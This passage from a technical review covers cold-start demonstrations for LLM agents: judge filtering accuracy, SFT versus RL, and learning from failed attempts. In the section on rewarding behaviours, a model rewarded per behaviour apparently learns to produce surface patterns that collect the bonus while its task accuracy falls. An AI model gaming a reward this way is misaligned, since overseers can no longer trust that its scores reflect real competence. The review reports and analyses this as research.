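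The weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another, which the phone rubric avoids. A trajectory with full marks for logic and answer support scores 0.5 and passes, even if it identifies no evidence. The filter kept about 140,000 trajectories, or 95%. On held-out questions, the teacher was right 59.7% of the time. If it did about as well on the training questions, more than a third of the retained demonstrations end in a wrong answer, even if all the rejected ones did too.

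The student's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 65.7% after it was trained to imitate a filtered set of these demonstrations, but the filter removed only 5% of the data and is unlikely to explain much of the gain. The RL stage that followed is better evidence of what the insight score measures, and it shows that arguing an answer well and getting it right are evidently different targets. Ordinary RL brought accuracy to 69.3% and the insight score, as given by a separate judge, to 0.47. Adding a reward for good insights raised the score to 0.63 but accuracy only to 70.6%. Late in that run, the student began to restate its findings instead of reaching a conclusion, and its reward for correct answers collapsed. Shao and colleagues also tried replacing the insight reward with a penalty for departing from what the same model would write if it knew the answer, which gave higher accuracy (73.8%) but a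 lower insight score (0.57).

### Reasoning written after the action

When a model writes the reasoning for an existing recording, it is already given the action that comes next. In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this for agents that carry out household tasks and control a robot arm in simulation. They give GPT-4o the task, the current image, the earlier actions and the action the agent took. GPT-4o then writes a description of the scene, a reflection on the steps so far and a plan. In the robot-arm tasks its descriptions were often wrong, so the researchers generated accurate ones from the simulator's internal data.

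MobileGen also gives its writer the screen that follows the action, much as WebSailor gives its writer the tool result. MobileGen's writer then writes the task instruction to fit what the agent did. Reasoning written to justify an action will usually match it, and an instruction written to describe a series of actions will usually fit them. The high rubric scores of such data are therefore partly a result of how the data is made.

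Whether this text can teach a student to choose actions depends on what it mentions. In use, the student writes its reasoning $z$ from the history $h$ and then picks the action $a$, so the loss for one step has two parts:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(z, a \mid h) = -\log \pi_\theta(z \mid h) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$$

If the reasoning contains "so I'll tap Save", the second part is close to zero, because the student can read the action straight from the text. The decision moves to the first part, where the student has to learn when to write "so I'll tap Save" from the history alone. It can learn this if the reasoning points to something in the history, such as the missing weekdays in the alarm example, but not if the stated reason depends on what the action later revealed, as WebSailor's rewritten reasoning may. *ERA* reduces this risk by withholding the result of the action from the writer.

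Yang, Wu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student with and without the reasoning. They also tested the student trained with reasoning when it had to act without writing any. Before training, the model's success rate on AndroidWorld was 3.5%.

| Reasoning | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| In training and in use | 13.0% | 25.2% |
| In training only | 8.7% | 18.3% |
| In neither | 5.2% | 12.2% |

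The gap between the top and bottom rows is about nine tasks after SFT and 15 after RL. The middle row suggests that some of the benefit remains when the student stops writing out its reasoning, although after SFT it is only four tasks. On a test of matching recorded actions on websites, the student scored lower after SFT with reasoning (32.0%) than without it (35.2%). Reasoning seems to help more when the agent has to deal with the consequences of its own actions.

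A student that copied the same reasoning with the standard SFT loss also scored just 5.2% on AndroidWorld. Reaching 13.0% required mixing in copies of the data without reasoning and giving more weight to the action. Tokens that describe the action count double in the loss, and those that give the click position count four times. For example, if a step has 210 tokens of reasoning, 60 that describe the action and 10 for the position, the new weights reduce the reasoning's share of the total weight from 75% to 57%.

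Removing the reasoning takes away the stated reasons and also reduces the amount of text the student writes before it acts. A more precise experiment would keep the length and the named action the same but replace the reason with one from another step. If the student did just as well, the content of the reasons would not be what helped.

### How often the judges are wrong

AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests LLM judges on 1,302 trajectories by web agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test for phones. Nine graduate students labelled 931 trajectories as successes or failures and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers then ran six judging methods, each with five language models. The judges were wrong on 9% to 24% of the trajectories. The method from AgentRewardBench, adapted for phones, was wrong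 on 11% to 17%. For comparison, pairs of human annotators disagreed on 11.6% of their initial labels.

A simple method that showed the judge 48 screenshots from across the trajectory was never significantly worse than the more elaborate methods. Showing the judge only the last screenshot lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points.

Different judge models make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined the cases that at least four out of five methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of the 48 such cases were successes that it rejected, often because it relied too heavily on the final screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that it accepted, for example when the task asked for the nearest car park and the agent picked a different one. If used to filter demonstrations, GPT-5-mini would tend to discard good attempts, and Qwen would tend to keep bad ones.

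Combining several judges can make a filter stricter. When at least three of the six methods (all run with GPT-5-mini) had to vote for success, 90.0% of the accepted trajectories were real successes, and the filter found 93.3% of all successes. With five votes, the figures were 95.1% and 67.4%. But agents had succeeded in 53% of these trajectories. On hard tasks the same error rates would give a much worse dataset, as this calculation for 1,000 attempts shows:

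| Teacher's success rate | Votes required | Good attempts kept | Bad attempts kept | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 3 of 6 | 493 | 55 | 90% |
| 53% | 5 of 6 | 356 | 18 | 95% |
| 5% | 3 of 6 | 47 | 110 | 30% |
| 5% | 5 of 6 | 34 | 37 | 48% |

If the teacher rarely succeeds, even an accurate judge reviews so many failures that the few it wrongly accepts outnumber the real successes. Good demonstrations are scarcest on hard tasks, so those tasks benefit most from a check by a program.

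Wang and colleagues also measured how judging errors affect training, though with RL rather than a cold start. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter agent with different sources of reward. The best success rate on the easier tasks was 54.6% with AndroidWorld's own rule-based checker and ranged from 39.9% to 45.4% with LLM judges. The most accurate LLM judge gave the highest rate in that range. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, since the rule-based checker also marked the final test.

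Judging the quality of individual steps or of the reasoning is harder than deciding whether a task succeeded. Studies often report agreement with humans as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The correction can be large. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a judge and human annotators marked which of 17 kinds of error occurred in each trajectory. They agreed on 88.0% of the labels, but kappa was only 0.54, which implies that chance would have produced about 74% agreement. The humans agreed with each other slightly less, on 86.8% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.47. Agreement was higher in *iPrefBench* (2026), where a judge and humans marked whether a phone agent had met specific criteria. They agreed 95.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate,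 Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, but it counts every case that the human called ambiguous as agreement.

Judges are more reliable on what an agent did than on what it meant or how well it reasoned. In *iOSWorld* (2026), the judge made no errors about taps and swipes but was wrong 13% to 16% of the time on criteria such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), kappa was 0.86 for the choice of tools and 0.64 for logical consistency. Filters for reasoning depend on the less reliable judgements.

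The choice of judge can also change which agent scores higher. Yang, Wu and colleagues had two judges score the same agents on live websites. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, their 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate was 19.3% and a GPT-5 agent's was 26.0%. With WebJudge-7B, a smaller model trained for this kind of judging, their agent's rate was 36.7% and the GPT-5 agent's was 33.3%.

A judge might also favour trajectories from its own model family, as researchers have found when language models grade written answers. Wang and colleagues tested for this among the phone agents and found no general leniency. The Qwen judge was harsher on its own family, wrongly accepting 8.8 percentage points fewer of that family's failures than the comparison predicted. GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference. These judges decided only whether a task had succeeded, and the most accurate method in the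 study gave the judge none of the agent's reasoning. A judge that scores reasoning is given much more text in the teacher's style, so a preference for familiar writing could still affect which demonstrations it keeps.

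## Can reinforcement learning do without demonstrations?

Collecting and judging demonstrations takes a lot of work, and many developers skip it. About half of the papers reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of research agents, use RL without first training on demonstrations.

Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026), in *Think, Look, and Revise*, ran RL with and without a cold start on a model that answers questions about images using tools such as an object detector. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports the same comparison for agents that do machine-learning development, and *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* reports it for a search agent. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *VideoAuto-R1*, trained a model to answer questions about videos. That model uses no tools, so the result applies to agents only by analogy.

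| Task | Student | Original model | SFT only | Direct RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions (CVBench) | 3B | 72.6% | 77.9% | 75.3% | 83.8% |
| Machine-learning development | 8B | 24.8% | 38.4% | 43.6% | 52.4% |
| Search (seven question sets) | 7B | 34.9% | 32.3% | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| Video questions (VideoMME) | 7B | 66.0% | 60.1% | 66.1% | 61.7% |

The cold start improved the final result in the two cases where SFT alone raised the score, while direct RL finished ahead in the two where SFT lowered it. This pattern doesn't always hold, since DeepSeek's cold start for R1 greatly improved its base model's mathematics, yet R1 was still behind R1-Zero after its next round of RL.

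### Format and strategy

A cold start can teach a format, such as the tags around a tool call or the fields in an answer. It can also teach a strategy, such as checking a tool's output before relying on it.

Models usually learn a format through RL much more easily than a strategy. Developers can explain a format's rules in the prompt, and a program can check every attempt against them, even if the final answer is wrong. If a model writes a valid call 30% of the time, 94% of groups of eight attempts contain both valid and invalid calls and therefore give a training signal. A strategy often earns a reward only through the final answer. If the model tries a strategy in 1% of its attempts and it works half the time, only about 4% of groups contain a success that came from it.

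*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) used direct RL for its main experiments because the original models already followed instructions well and earlier work had found that a cold start made little difference. It added a cold start to teach an agent to recognise when its reasoning had gone astray and start again, which the original model rarely did. GPT-4o inserted a few steps of muddled reasoning, followed by a restart, into existing examples, and the student learned to copy the result.

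### When the model almost never succeeds

*GUI-Rise* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to operate websites and phones, tracking format and actions separately. The demonstrations combined recorded correct actions with reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards. During RL, the model proposed an action for each recorded screen and earned separate rewards for following the output format, choosing the right type of action and clicking inside the right element.

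On websites from the Mind2Web dataset, the reward for click position stayed near zero throughout direct RL, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. On simpler phone screens from the AITW dataset, direct RL ended only 1.5 points behind the cold-started run in action reward. Both results are rewards during training, so they don't show how well the models perform on new tasks.

On both datasets, the model was following the format consistently within 30 iterations, so the format was not the obstacle. On Mind2Web, direct RL failed to learn where to click, which is more a perceptual skill than a strategy. Liu, Wang and colleagues point to the high resolution and dense layout of the web pages. By a rough calculation, a model clicking at random would hit a button covering 0.1% of a page in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts, compared with 15% for a button covering 2% of a phone screen.

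Hard web searches pose a similar problem, because an agent must take many correct steps before it receives any reward. In WebSailor, the agent reached a much higher final score with a small cold start than with direct RL.

A model trained directly with RL can also end up avoiding the skill altogether. In preliminary runs for *ImagineAgent* (2026), which trains a model to recognise how people interact with objects in images, the model called its tools less and less. Rewarding tool use doesn't necessarily solve this. When Zhang and colleagues tried it in *ASTER*, the model made more calls at first but often reverted to using the tool for shallow checks.

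An unusual format can cause the same kind of failure. *BAGEN* (2026) trains models to estimate a range for how much of its budget an agent will need. Without SFT to teach the format, the models did not reliably learn to give a range and ended up answering "impossible" every time.

### What the demonstrations add

The image agent improved somewhat with direct RL but much more with both SFT and RL. On CVBench, a test of counting and spatial relations, SFT alone added 5.3 points and direct RL added 2.8. Together they added 11.3, more than the sum of their separate gains.

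Cheng and colleagues designed the demonstrations, 4,000 examples produced by Gemini-2.5-Pro, to teach a strategy of checking evidence. In some examples, the model accepted correct tool output. In others, it retried the tool with a better request or relied on its own view of the image. The results are consistent with the model learning this strategy, but two details complicate that interpretation.

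One possible explanation is that the reward favored the cold-started model. During RL, the model earned an extra point for a correct answer if its reasoning contained the word "re-examine", and lost a point if it used the word and answered wrongly. The demonstrations had taught the cold-started model to write this word whenever it began a check, which may have given it an advantage. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the cold-started model still reached 79.2%, about four points above direct RL, when the rewards for this word and for locating objects were both removed.

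CVBench also may not require checking tools at all. A copy of the student that learned from ordinary demonstrations without tools scored 82.8% before any RL, nearly as high as the finished agent. The case for the checking strategy is stronger across all nine of the paper's benchmarks, where the finished agent averaged 67.9%, compared with 63.1% for the copy without tools.

The search agent gives clearer evidence of format learning. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* describes its final scores with and without a cold start as comparable, although direct RL scored 1.7 points higher in the detailed results. With about 52,000 test questions, the gap is too large to come from the chance selection of questions, but it could come from ordinary variation between training runs.

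The model could learn little new strategy from these demonstrations because it had produced them itself. The developers ran the original model and kept 600 trajectories that reached the right answer, recorded at least one fact properly and followed the required format. The prompt also explained the format and included an example. SFT could therefore make the model more consistent at something it could already do, which fits the finding that only direct RL ever collapsed into garbled calls. The experiment doesn't show whether demonstrations of a stronger model's way of searching would have raised the final score.

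In machine-learning development, the value of the cold start depended on the kind of RL that followed. When RL rewarded only the final outcome, the 8-billion-parameter agent reached 29.6% without a cold start and 39.2% with one. But SFT alone had already brought it to 38.4%, so this RL added less than a point. SPICE, the paper's own RL method, which produced the scores in the table, added 14 points after the cold start.

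The advantage carried over to unfamiliar tasks but was smaller. With SPICE, the cold start added 8.8 points on familiar kinds of task and 5.0 on unfamiliar ones. For a 35-billion-parameter model, it added 10.4 and 5.0. The agents may have learned a strategy that transfers, or they may have become more fluent with the tools, which were the same in every task. All the runs had 100 RL updates, but the cold-started agents also had SFT, so direct RL might have narrowed the gap with more training.

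### When demonstrations do harm

The video model lost about six points on VideoMME after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a public collection of written reasoning, and RL then recovered fewer than two of them. Direct RL, without SFT, barely improved the original model's score on this test, so most of the gap between the two final scores comes from the SFT loss that RL did not recover. On another test, MVBench, direct RL raised the score from 67.1% to 71.2%, while the model trained with SFT and then RL finished at 64.3%.

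Liu, Zhuge and colleagues say that SFT can teach the output format, a way of reasoning and general knowledge. They argue that modern models need little help with the format or the knowledge, so the value of SFT depends on the quality of the reasoning, and they blame poor reasoning in the demonstrations in this case. But written reasoning may be of little use for these questions, in which case better demonstrations of the same kind might not have helped much either. Video-R1, a model from the project that produced the demonstrations, scored 64.3% on VideoMME when it wrote out its reasoning and 64.6% when it answered directly.

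Direct RL also had favourable conditions. The researchers ran the original model eight times on each question and discarded those it always or never answered correctly. The remaining questions were likely to give a training signal from the start, unlike the web pages in *GUI-Rise*.

A cold start can also harm an agent that uses tools. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which trains agents to help simulated users, GRPO worked better without a cold start. The paper suggests it narrowed the agent's exploration. GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so it may then have reinforced repeated tool calls along with the useful ones.

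The paper's own method, STAGPO, seems to benefit from the same narrowing that can hurt another RL method. It compares the turns that different attempts take from the same situation, and a more uniform agent reaches the same situations more often. On ToolWOZ, one of the paper's tests, the share of turns with such a match rose from 30% to 48% during training after a cold start, but fell from 24% to 19% without one.

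*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives some theoretical support to these patterns. In its simplified model of training, the best share of computing power to spend on RL rises as the original model gets better and as the demonstrations get noisier. If the demonstrations contain no errors, it is best to spend everything on SFT. This fits the contrast between the web agent, which could hardly begin without help, and the video model, which was already capable and copied reasoning of doubtful quality.

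### How much copying is enough

*SPEAR* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of cold-start data for a 4-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. The student learned to copy a teacher's solutions to some of the 7,500 training problems through SFT and practised the rest with RL. The final score was highest when 30% of the problems were used for SFT, and it declined gradually above that share.

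The researchers suggest that too much copying makes the student try a narrower range of solutions. But every problem they moved into SFT was no longer available for RL, so the decline may partly be due to less RL practice. Even the run with no SFT depended on the teacher, because the RL reward gave partial credit for following the steps of the teacher's solutions. The 30% figure is therefore about how to divide a teacher's influence between two stages, and it comes from a model that writes a single reply instead of acting over many steps.

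*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) started RL from versions of a screen-navigation agent trained with one to five passes over the demonstrations. The version with one pass started RL with a lower reward but learned faster and finished highest. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) also found that too many passes left a model with less to gain from RL, but a single pass wasn't always best. With the same computing power for SFT, a few passes over a smaller dataset gave a better final result than one pass over a larger one.

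Demonstrations can also reduce the amount of RL an agent needs without raising its final score. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent trained with 60 demonstrations and 400 RL attempts succeeded 85% of the time. RL alone reached 88% but needed 5,000 attempts. The guide assumes that one demonstration costs as much as ten attempts because of the human labour involved, which makes the combination a fifth as expensive as RL alone. Demonstrations from a strong model may cost less than human ones.

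Using that smaller budget entirely for 100 demonstrations gave 95% on familiar tasks but only 55% on harder ones. The demonstrations also had to suit the task, since the agent's policy quickly collapsed during RL when they came from a different domain.

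## Does it matter whether the demonstrated attempt succeeded?

Developers building a cold-start dataset usually begin by discarding every attempt with a wrong answer. An experiment in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., March 2025) gave an early reason to question this. It used RL to train two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 solved about 60% of the games and Meta's Llama 3.2 about 30%. Even before RL, Qwen often checked its results and backed out of dead ends, which Llama rarely did.

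The researchers then gave Llama a cold start on 1,000 solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. After RL, Llama did at least as well as Qwen. A version of the dataset with only wrong solutions worked just as well. Placeholder text of the same length did not help, and Llama stayed at 30% to 35%.

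A wrong solution could be useful here. In an invented example with the numbers above, a demonstration computes (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 = 23, marks this as too low, returns to 30 − 25 = 5, then computes (5 + 4) × 3 = 27 and submits that. The answer is wrong, but the arithmetic, the check and the return to an earlier step are sound. The student also can't reuse the wrong answer, because the next game has different numbers.

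RL didn't preserve all four habits. Checking and backtracking became more common, while subgoals and working backwards faded.

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on eight kinds of puzzle. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct RL, sorted the copies' solutions into right and wrong, and used one set or the other as a cold start for a fresh copy. Sudoku couldn't be compared because the model never produced a correct solution. On six of the other seven puzzles, right and wrong demonstrations either both raised the final score or both lowered it, relative to direct RL.

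Another experiment varied the amount of backtracking in demonstrations that all ended correctly. On Countdown, the 3-billion-parameter student finished at 38.9% after demonstrations with no backtracking, 69.7% with one backtrack and 32.4% with three. Sudoku needed five backtracks, while results on an easier pattern puzzle were best with none. How the demonstrations reached the answer therefore made a large difference even when every answer was right, but more backtracking did not always help.

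### Selecting searches by behaviour

These puzzle solvers write a single reply. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) applies the idea to agents that search the web, using a method called Behavior Priming.

They began with 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had not. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the two attempts at each question, explained why one succeeded, and listed the behaviours responsible. Gemini 2.5 Pro merged the lists into four:

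- **Information verification:** checking a fact against several sources and citing evidence.
- **Authority evaluation:** noticing conflicts between sources and preferring the more reliable ones.
- **Adaptive search:** narrowing or broadening the next query in light of the last results.
- **Error recovery:** recognising a mistake or a failed approach and changing course.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then made ten attempts at each question in a larger training set, and a language model marked which behaviours each attempt contained. The researchers built several cold-start datasets from this pool, each with about 20,000 steps. Every student then went through 300 training steps of GRPO, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The scores below are for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over GAIA, WebWalkerQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

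| Demonstrations | Attempts | Steps per attempt | Correct | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct RL) | – | – | – | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| Random sample | 4,300 | 4.6 | 40% | 12.5% | 18.4% |
| Correct answers | 5,100 | 3.9 | 100% | 12.6% | 20.0% |
| All four behaviours | 2,900 | 6.8 | 50% | 11.8% | 22.3% |
| Four behaviours, all correct | 3,400 | 5.9 | 100% | 11.3% | 23.6% |
| Four behaviours, all wrong | 2,600 | 7.6 | 0% | 9.3% | 23.5% |

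Training on correct-answer demonstrations gave slightly higher scores than training on behaviour-selected ones immediately after SFT, but lower scores after RL. The student trained only on failed attempts had the lowest score of any cold-started student before RL, but after RL it matched the student trained only on successful attempts.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than correct answers. Their clearest support comes from comparing two datasets in which every answer was correct. Requiring the four behaviours in one of them raised the final score from 20.0% to 23.6%. The gain doesn't seem to come from learning the format, since a model trained with direct RL learned to produce valid actions within 20 steps.

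### How solid is the result?

Some of the gaps are small. This test includes only 103 GAIA questions, of which the behaviour-selected student answered 22 correctly and the student trained on correct answers answered 18. That four-question difference accounts for more than half of the 2.3-point lead in the overall average.

The dataset with a mixture of right and wrong answers gives a rough idea of the noise. If correctness made no difference, the mixed set should have scored about the same as the all-correct and all-wrong sets, but it scored more than a point below both. A gap of a point may therefore mean little, and the near-tie between 23.5% and 23.6% is partly luck. The experiment is too noisy to show whether wrong demonstrations are somewhat worse or somewhat better than correct ones.

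The results for the other student, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, support the ranking once an error is corrected. The paper reports an overall score of 13.3% for correct-answer demonstrations, below direct RL (14.5%), but the three scores behind that figure average 17.4%. Correcting it reduces the lead of behaviour-selected demonstrations (19.9%) over correct-answer ones from 6.6 points to 2.5, and puts the methods in the same order as for Qwen. Behaviour-selected demonstrations also beat the next best method for both students, by 1.6 and 2.2 points, on seven sets of questions that mostly require combining several facts. But the all-wrong dataset was used only for Qwen and only for the web benchmarks, so the most surprising result comes from a single student and a single teacher.

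Length is a more serious problem. The datasets were matched by total steps, but the behaviour-selected attempts were much longer, averaging 6.8 steps against 3.9 for the correct-answer ones. *ASTER* found that long demonstrations made a better starting point than short ones. Hard questions give an agent more chances to resolve conflicts and recover from errors, so selecting for those behaviours probably also selects for difficulty. The all-wrong attempts were the longest, and their length may have offset some of the harm from their errors. A stricter test would compare attempts of equal length on the same questions.

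There is also a question about how the researchers found the behaviours. Each pair set a Gemini success against a Qwen failure, so a habit could make the list simply because Gemini has it and a small model doesn't. The makeup of the datasets allows a rough check within Gemini's own attempts. The random sample was 40% correct, so its behaviour rates and those of the correct-answer dataset imply approximate rates for the failures:

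| Behaviour | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Information verification | 86% | 62% |
| Authority evaluation | 52% | 36% |
| Adaptive search | 53% | 52% |
| Error recovery | 28% | 42% |

Checking facts and weighing sources were more common in successful attempts. Adaptive search was about equally common in successful and failed attempts. Error recovery was more common in failed ones, presumably because they had more errors to recover from, though a student model might still benefit from seeing how to recover.

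A sample transcript raises a different doubt. In it, the trained student correctly finds how many patients took part in an acne trial, but its reasoning also mentions checking a quotation against "Greetham's article" and looking for government data on aquatic species. The same sentences appear elsewhere in the paper as examples of the behaviours. Either the researchers pasted stock examples into the transcript, or the student had memorised phrases from unrelated searches. If the student had memorised them, a judge counting behaviours could mistake a recited phrase for a habit.

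### Rewarding the behaviours instead

If these behaviours are useful, RL might be expected to discover them, or developers could reward them directly and skip the demonstrations. Jin and colleagues looked at both possibilities with Qwen3-1.7B. Direct RL made most of the behaviours rarer. They then added a bonus for each kind of behaviour in an attempt:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.1 \times N$$

Here $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of different behaviours that appear, from 0 to 4.

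| | Before RL | Direct RL | RL with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information verification | 28.3% | 25.2% | 67.3% |
| Authority evaluation | 18.1% | 9.8% | 50.8% |
| Error recovery | 39.7% | 11.2% | 86.5% |
| GAIA score | 3.9% | 16.3% | 7.8% |

The bonus made the behaviours far more common, but the agent got worse at GAIA. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's main results give direct RL a score of 11.7% instead of 16.3%. With the lower score, the drop is only four questions. The bonus made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

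The researchers attribute this to the model learning to produce the surface pattern of each behaviour to collect the reward. GRPO makes this easy because it compares attempts only within a group and rescales the differences, so a bonus of 0.1 per behaviour can have a large effect even when a right answer earns 1. Suppose all eight attempts at a question fail, and one of them shows all four behaviours while the others show none. The rewards are 0.4 and seven zeros, and the attempt with the behaviours gets an advantage of about +2.6, the same as a lone correct answer would get without the bonus. If a model fails most questions, many groups will contain no correct answer, and the bonus alone will determine what the model learns from them.

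Giving the bonus only when the answer is correct would remove this incentive. Cheng and colleagues set a similar condition on their image agent's reward for writing "re-examine". Jin and colleagues didn't try that version, so their result is evidence against one simple reward, and a better one might still replace demonstrations.

### What a failed attempt contains

A wrong final answer is weak evidence that the earlier steps were wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes a written solution as a mixture of sound and faulty steps, many of them reusable even when the final answer is wrong. In the all-wrong search dataset, each step was a separate training example, so the 2,600 attempts contributed at most 2,600 wrong final answers, or about 13% of the 20,000 examples. Most of the rest were searches and the reasoning behind them. Some may have been misguided, but the student was still copying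 a fairly capable searcher most of the time. These results therefore don't test what happens when a student copies a teacher whose individual steps are mostly bad.

Work on mathematics supports this explanation, although it measures students straight after SFT. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. Across several Qwen and Llama students, those trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones. On the training problems themselves, a 4-billion-parameter student rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after copying wrong solutions to them, so it had evidently learned something other than the answers. Copying correct solutions raised its accuracy only slightly higher, to 36.4%.

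Wrong solutions became less useful as the number of correct ones grew. With only 512 correct solutions, adding five wrong ones for each raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average from 20.4% to 26.4%. The larger dataset also meant six times as much training, which could explain part of the gain.

Discarding failures can also remove the hardest problems. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a student model trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% when trained on only the 421 correct ones. The gap is two questions, and the datasets differed in size, but the filter had disproportionately removed long attempts at difficult problems. *Terminal-World* (2026) reports that dropping failed attempts at command-line tasks hurt performance more than shrinking the dataset did, the opposite of what *CLI-Universe* found.

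### Errors that do damage

Some kinds of error in demonstrations harm student models much more than others. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged 4,618 correct mathematics solutions in different ways and trained a 32-billion-parameter student model on each version.

| Training data | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
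| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |

Most of the gap between training on correct answers and training on wrong ones comes from three questions on one 30-question test. Shuffling the steps, by contrast, eliminated the entire benefit of training, even though each step was intact and the final solution stayed correct. The student model seems to need demonstrations in which each step leads to the next.

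RL does not necessarily repair this kind of damage. Cai and colleagues took their best backtracking demonstrations and paired each puzzle with another puzzle's solution. This kept the format and the backtracking, but RL then made almost no progress. After reading some of the student's output, the researchers concluded that the student had learned false links between puzzles and solutions, which RL could not undo. In the sample they print, the student still labels a step as a mistake and goes back to an earlier one, but its final answer doesn't match its working. A demonstration can be useful even if it fails to solve its problem, as long as it is an attempt at that problem.

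Correct steps matter more in some settings. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studies artificial school-level math problems in which a program can check every step. Clean reasoning in the training data substantially improved accuracy on problems outside the training range. The student model also learned to include unnecessary quantities when all the training solutions did. Only 40% of its solutions to problems of a certain length were free of them, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training.

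For agents, *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which presents a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, found that SFT benefited most from trajectories with correct outcomes, valid actions and coherent steps. This is consistent with the search results, where correct answers also looked best until RL began. A successful attempt can still contain bad steps. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains a team of agents to analyse disasters from map data, points out that a later agent can make up for an earlier one breaking the rules. Copying the whole attempt would then teach the earlier agent to tolerate violations.

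Many papers that use only successful attempts for the cold start don't test whether filtering out failures helps. *T²PO* trained a shopping agent on its own high-scoring attempts before RL. Without this stage, the agent's final success rate fell from 81.6% to 61.3%, but there was no comparison run with low-scoring attempts to show how much the selection contributed.

Bad demonstrations can also leave RL with more to undo. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier work on models that read images, in which SFT taught imitation reasoning full of uninformative or incorrect steps, which hurt the RL that followed. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) describes the problem in a simpler agent, a network that estimates how much reward each available action will bring. This agent writes no reasoning, so it can't learn a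 good reasoning habit from a demonstration that chose the wrong action. When it learned from a language model's advice, it tended to repeat the wrong actions along with the right ones and had to unlearn the wrong ones during RL.

The same work found another use for failed attempts. It uses every attempt, good or bad, to estimate how promising each situation is. The network then starts RL with the same estimate for every action available in that situation, so its estimates initially distinguish between situations but don't favor the actions the language model recommended.

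## Why can a lower score after the cold start lead to a better agent?

In Jin and colleagues' search experiment, the models that scored highest after copying did not finish highest after RL. ASTER, the mathematics agent with a code interpreter, is a more extreme case because it was worse after its cold start than the model it began from, but well ahead of that model after RL. Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and tested them on AIME 2025 and on HMMT, a harder contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

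| Student and test | Before training | After the cold start | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 72.7% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| 4B, HMMT 2025 | 48.1% | 43.3% | 73.3% |
| 1.7B, AIME 2025 | 38.3% | 19.0% | 59.6% |
| 1.7B, HMMT 2025 | 25.8% | 11.3% | 47.5% |

Both students' scores also fell and then recovered on the paper's two other contests. AIME has only 30 questions, so the larger student's 18-point drop is about five questions.

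### What the drop measures

Part of the drop comes from comparing two ways of working. The 72.7% is for a model that reasons in text alone, and the 54.6% is for one that writes and runs code. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 4-billion-parameter model an interpreter without any training. Its score on HMMT fell from 68.8% to 58.3%. On BeyondAIME, another contest set, its score fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, although it made only about seven tool calls per hundred attempts. ASTER's results don't include a score for the untrained model with the tool, so they don't show how much of the 18-point drop is due to copying.

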